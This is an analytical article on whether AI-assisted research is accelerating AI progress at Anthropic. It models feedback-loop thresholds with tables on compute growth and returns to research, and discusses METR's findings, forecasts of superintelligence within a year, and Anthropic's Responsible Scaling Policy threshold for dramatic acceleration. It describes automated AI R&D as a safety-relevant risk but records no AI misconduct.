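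Accounting for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas changes these numbers a great deal. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year, that σ and *r* are both 1, and that doubling research effort doubles the pace at any given moment. After six months at twice the old pace, algorithms are 1.7 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, and the labour needed to maintain that pace has risen from 4 times to 12 times the old level. At three times the old pace, the labour needed rises from 9 times to 81 times the old level over the same six months.

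Even Anthropic's employees report gains far below 81-fold. Algorithms may therefore be improving closer to twice as fast, the difficulty of finding new ideas may be rising more slowly than an *r* of 1 implies, or additional experimental compute may have helped. In this example, doubling experimental compute would halve the labour needed.

### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

Anthropic's staff and compute kept growing while its progress accelerated. In September, before METR's results appeared, Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI progress could keep accelerating without such growth.

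With an *r* of 1, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before. If people and hardware stay constant, progress keeps its pace only if each doubling also makes AI useful enough to double research productivity. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI, so research productivity must double every 4.5 points. This is their threshold of 15 per cent per point, or 1/6.5, where 6.5 is the number of points gained when efficiency grows 2.7-fold.

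Reports from engineers suggest that AI has made them about four times as productive while the index rose 16 points. That is one doubling every eight points, or about 9 per cent per point. The feedback loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to reach the threshold.

The threshold moves if research compute has grown faster than an *r* of 1 implies, because past progress then took more research effort and the returns to that effort were lower. The table assumes that efficiency tripled every year, that staff grew 2.3-fold, and that compute has two-thirds of the weight in research.

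| Growth of research compute per year | *r* | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 1.24 | 12% |
| 3.7× | 0.96 | 16% |
| 5× | 0.81 | 19% |
| 10× | 0.61 | 25% |

After ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's compute spending grew 3.7-fold a year, a rate that gives almost the same threshold as Cunningham and colleagues' assumption. If compute for research grew faster than total compute, the threshold could be well above 15 per cent. Algorithms whose advantage depends on larger training runs would raise it further.

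The 9 per cent gain also applies only to engineers. If labour has half the weight in research and experimental compute stays fixed, research as a whole becomes about 4.5 per cent more productive. If labour has a third of the weight, the gain is 3 per cent, and the loop would have to be five times as strong to sustain an acceleration.

The writer Ramez Naam is similarly pessimistic. He estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, and expects very rapid progress but no sudden explosion. His evidence includes how often agents still need help. At OpenAI, agents completed only 86 per cent of research tasks without human intervention, even when the task would take a person less than 15 minutes. Anthropic's models collaborate on or lead more than 90 per cent of its R&D tasks, but its published data include no tasks that the models completed autonomously.

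If people have to step in this often, their time may limit research more than chips do, and running more agents would not remove that limit. But agents that can't work alone can still make researchers much faster, and METR heard at Anthropic that AI speeds up research mainly in this way. Naam's figures from OpenAI also end in July, when Anthropic finished training the first of the three unreleased models.

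### Does METR's result change the calibration?

METR found that progress had sped up, but this alone does not show that the loop has passed the threshold. A weaker loop can also speed up progress while the number of researchers and the amount of hardware keep growing.

Suppose the loop has half the threshold strength. Each unit of progress from additional people and hardware then produces another half unit through better AI, which produces a quarter, and so on. The total approaches two units, so progress settles at twice its old pace. In general, if *s* is the loop's strength as a fraction of the threshold, the final pace is 1/(1 − *s*) times the old one. With 9 per cent per point against a threshold of 15, *s* is 0.6 and the final pace is 2.5 times the old one. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate is therefore compatible with an acceleration as large as METR's.

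The pace of progress takes time to settle, though, so if the loop started only in October 2025, it must have been stronger to produce the same average speed-up within a year. The next table gives the loop's strength in both cases, assuming AI caused the whole acceleration. The last column also assumes that effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, half of it from better algorithms, that *r* is 1, and that doubling research effort doubles the pace at any given moment.

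| Measured speed-up | Strength if progress has settled | Strength if the loop started in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (low end) | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 1.9× (estimate) | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| 2.8× (high end) | 0.64 | 1.05 |

If AI caused only 80 per cent of the acceleration, the strengths in the middle row fall to 0.42 and 0.79. Engineers were already using coding agents in October 2025, so the loop did not start from nothing then, and the true value probably lies between the columns. METR's estimate therefore puts the loop below the threshold of 1, but possibly close to it. Only the high end of the range in the last column is above the threshold.

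The staff polls allow another rough check. Employees reported about twice the gain from Anthropic's best internal model that they had reported a few months earlier from Claude Mythos 5. If effective compute used to grow tenfold a year, the index rose about 15 points a year then and would rise about 28 now. At that rate, the index would rise 4.5 points in about two months, so research productivity would have to double every two months to reach the threshold. A doubling of labour productivity in a few months falls short of this, especially when experiments make up half of research.

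### What if the acceleration compounds?

Cotra expects AI to speed up researchers more and more as it improves, and calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This is far earlier than most outside researchers had projected. Earlier in 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast that even an automated coder would arrive around 2028.

Compute matters a great deal in such an extrapolation, but new chips would hardly change the result, because the world's stock of compute grows about 2.6-fold a year, while Cotra's estimate of the labour gain is already tenfold. If AI made researchers another ten times as fast, algorithmic progress at a given difficulty would become 3.2 times faster at a σ of 1, 2.2 times faster at 0.83 and only 1.6 times faster at 0.71. The doubling observed so far does little to show which value is right, but over the next year they would lead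 to very different results.

Ideas would get harder to find, which would offset part of even the largest gain from AI. Under the earlier assumptions of equal weights, an *r* of 1 and efficiency that used to triple every year, the gain would have to grow ninefold every year for algorithms to keep improving at twice their old pace. If labour had a third of the weight instead of half, the gain would have to grow 27-fold every year. Further acceleration would require even faster growth.

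METR's estimate is still a reason to take the possibility of fast progress more seriously. Mowshowitz recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR is right, researchers have already gained more from AI labour than such forecasts implied, despite limited compute.

### What the laboratories say

Anthropic has its own reason to determine how much of the acceleration comes from compute. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, meeting the threshold requires the company to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic told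 investors in early November that it might "imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

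KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public document "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

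Many of METR's conclusions match McCandlish's. He says AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it is hard to say exactly how much. He also points to METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He does not name compute as a limit in his statement, whereas OpenAI did in its account of its own research.

McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands against its policy. The analysis would need to report growth in compute for experiments and for agents separately from growth in training compute to show how much of the speed-up came from compute. Anthropic may be unwilling to publish those figures, since it has already withheld details of what drives the speed-up.
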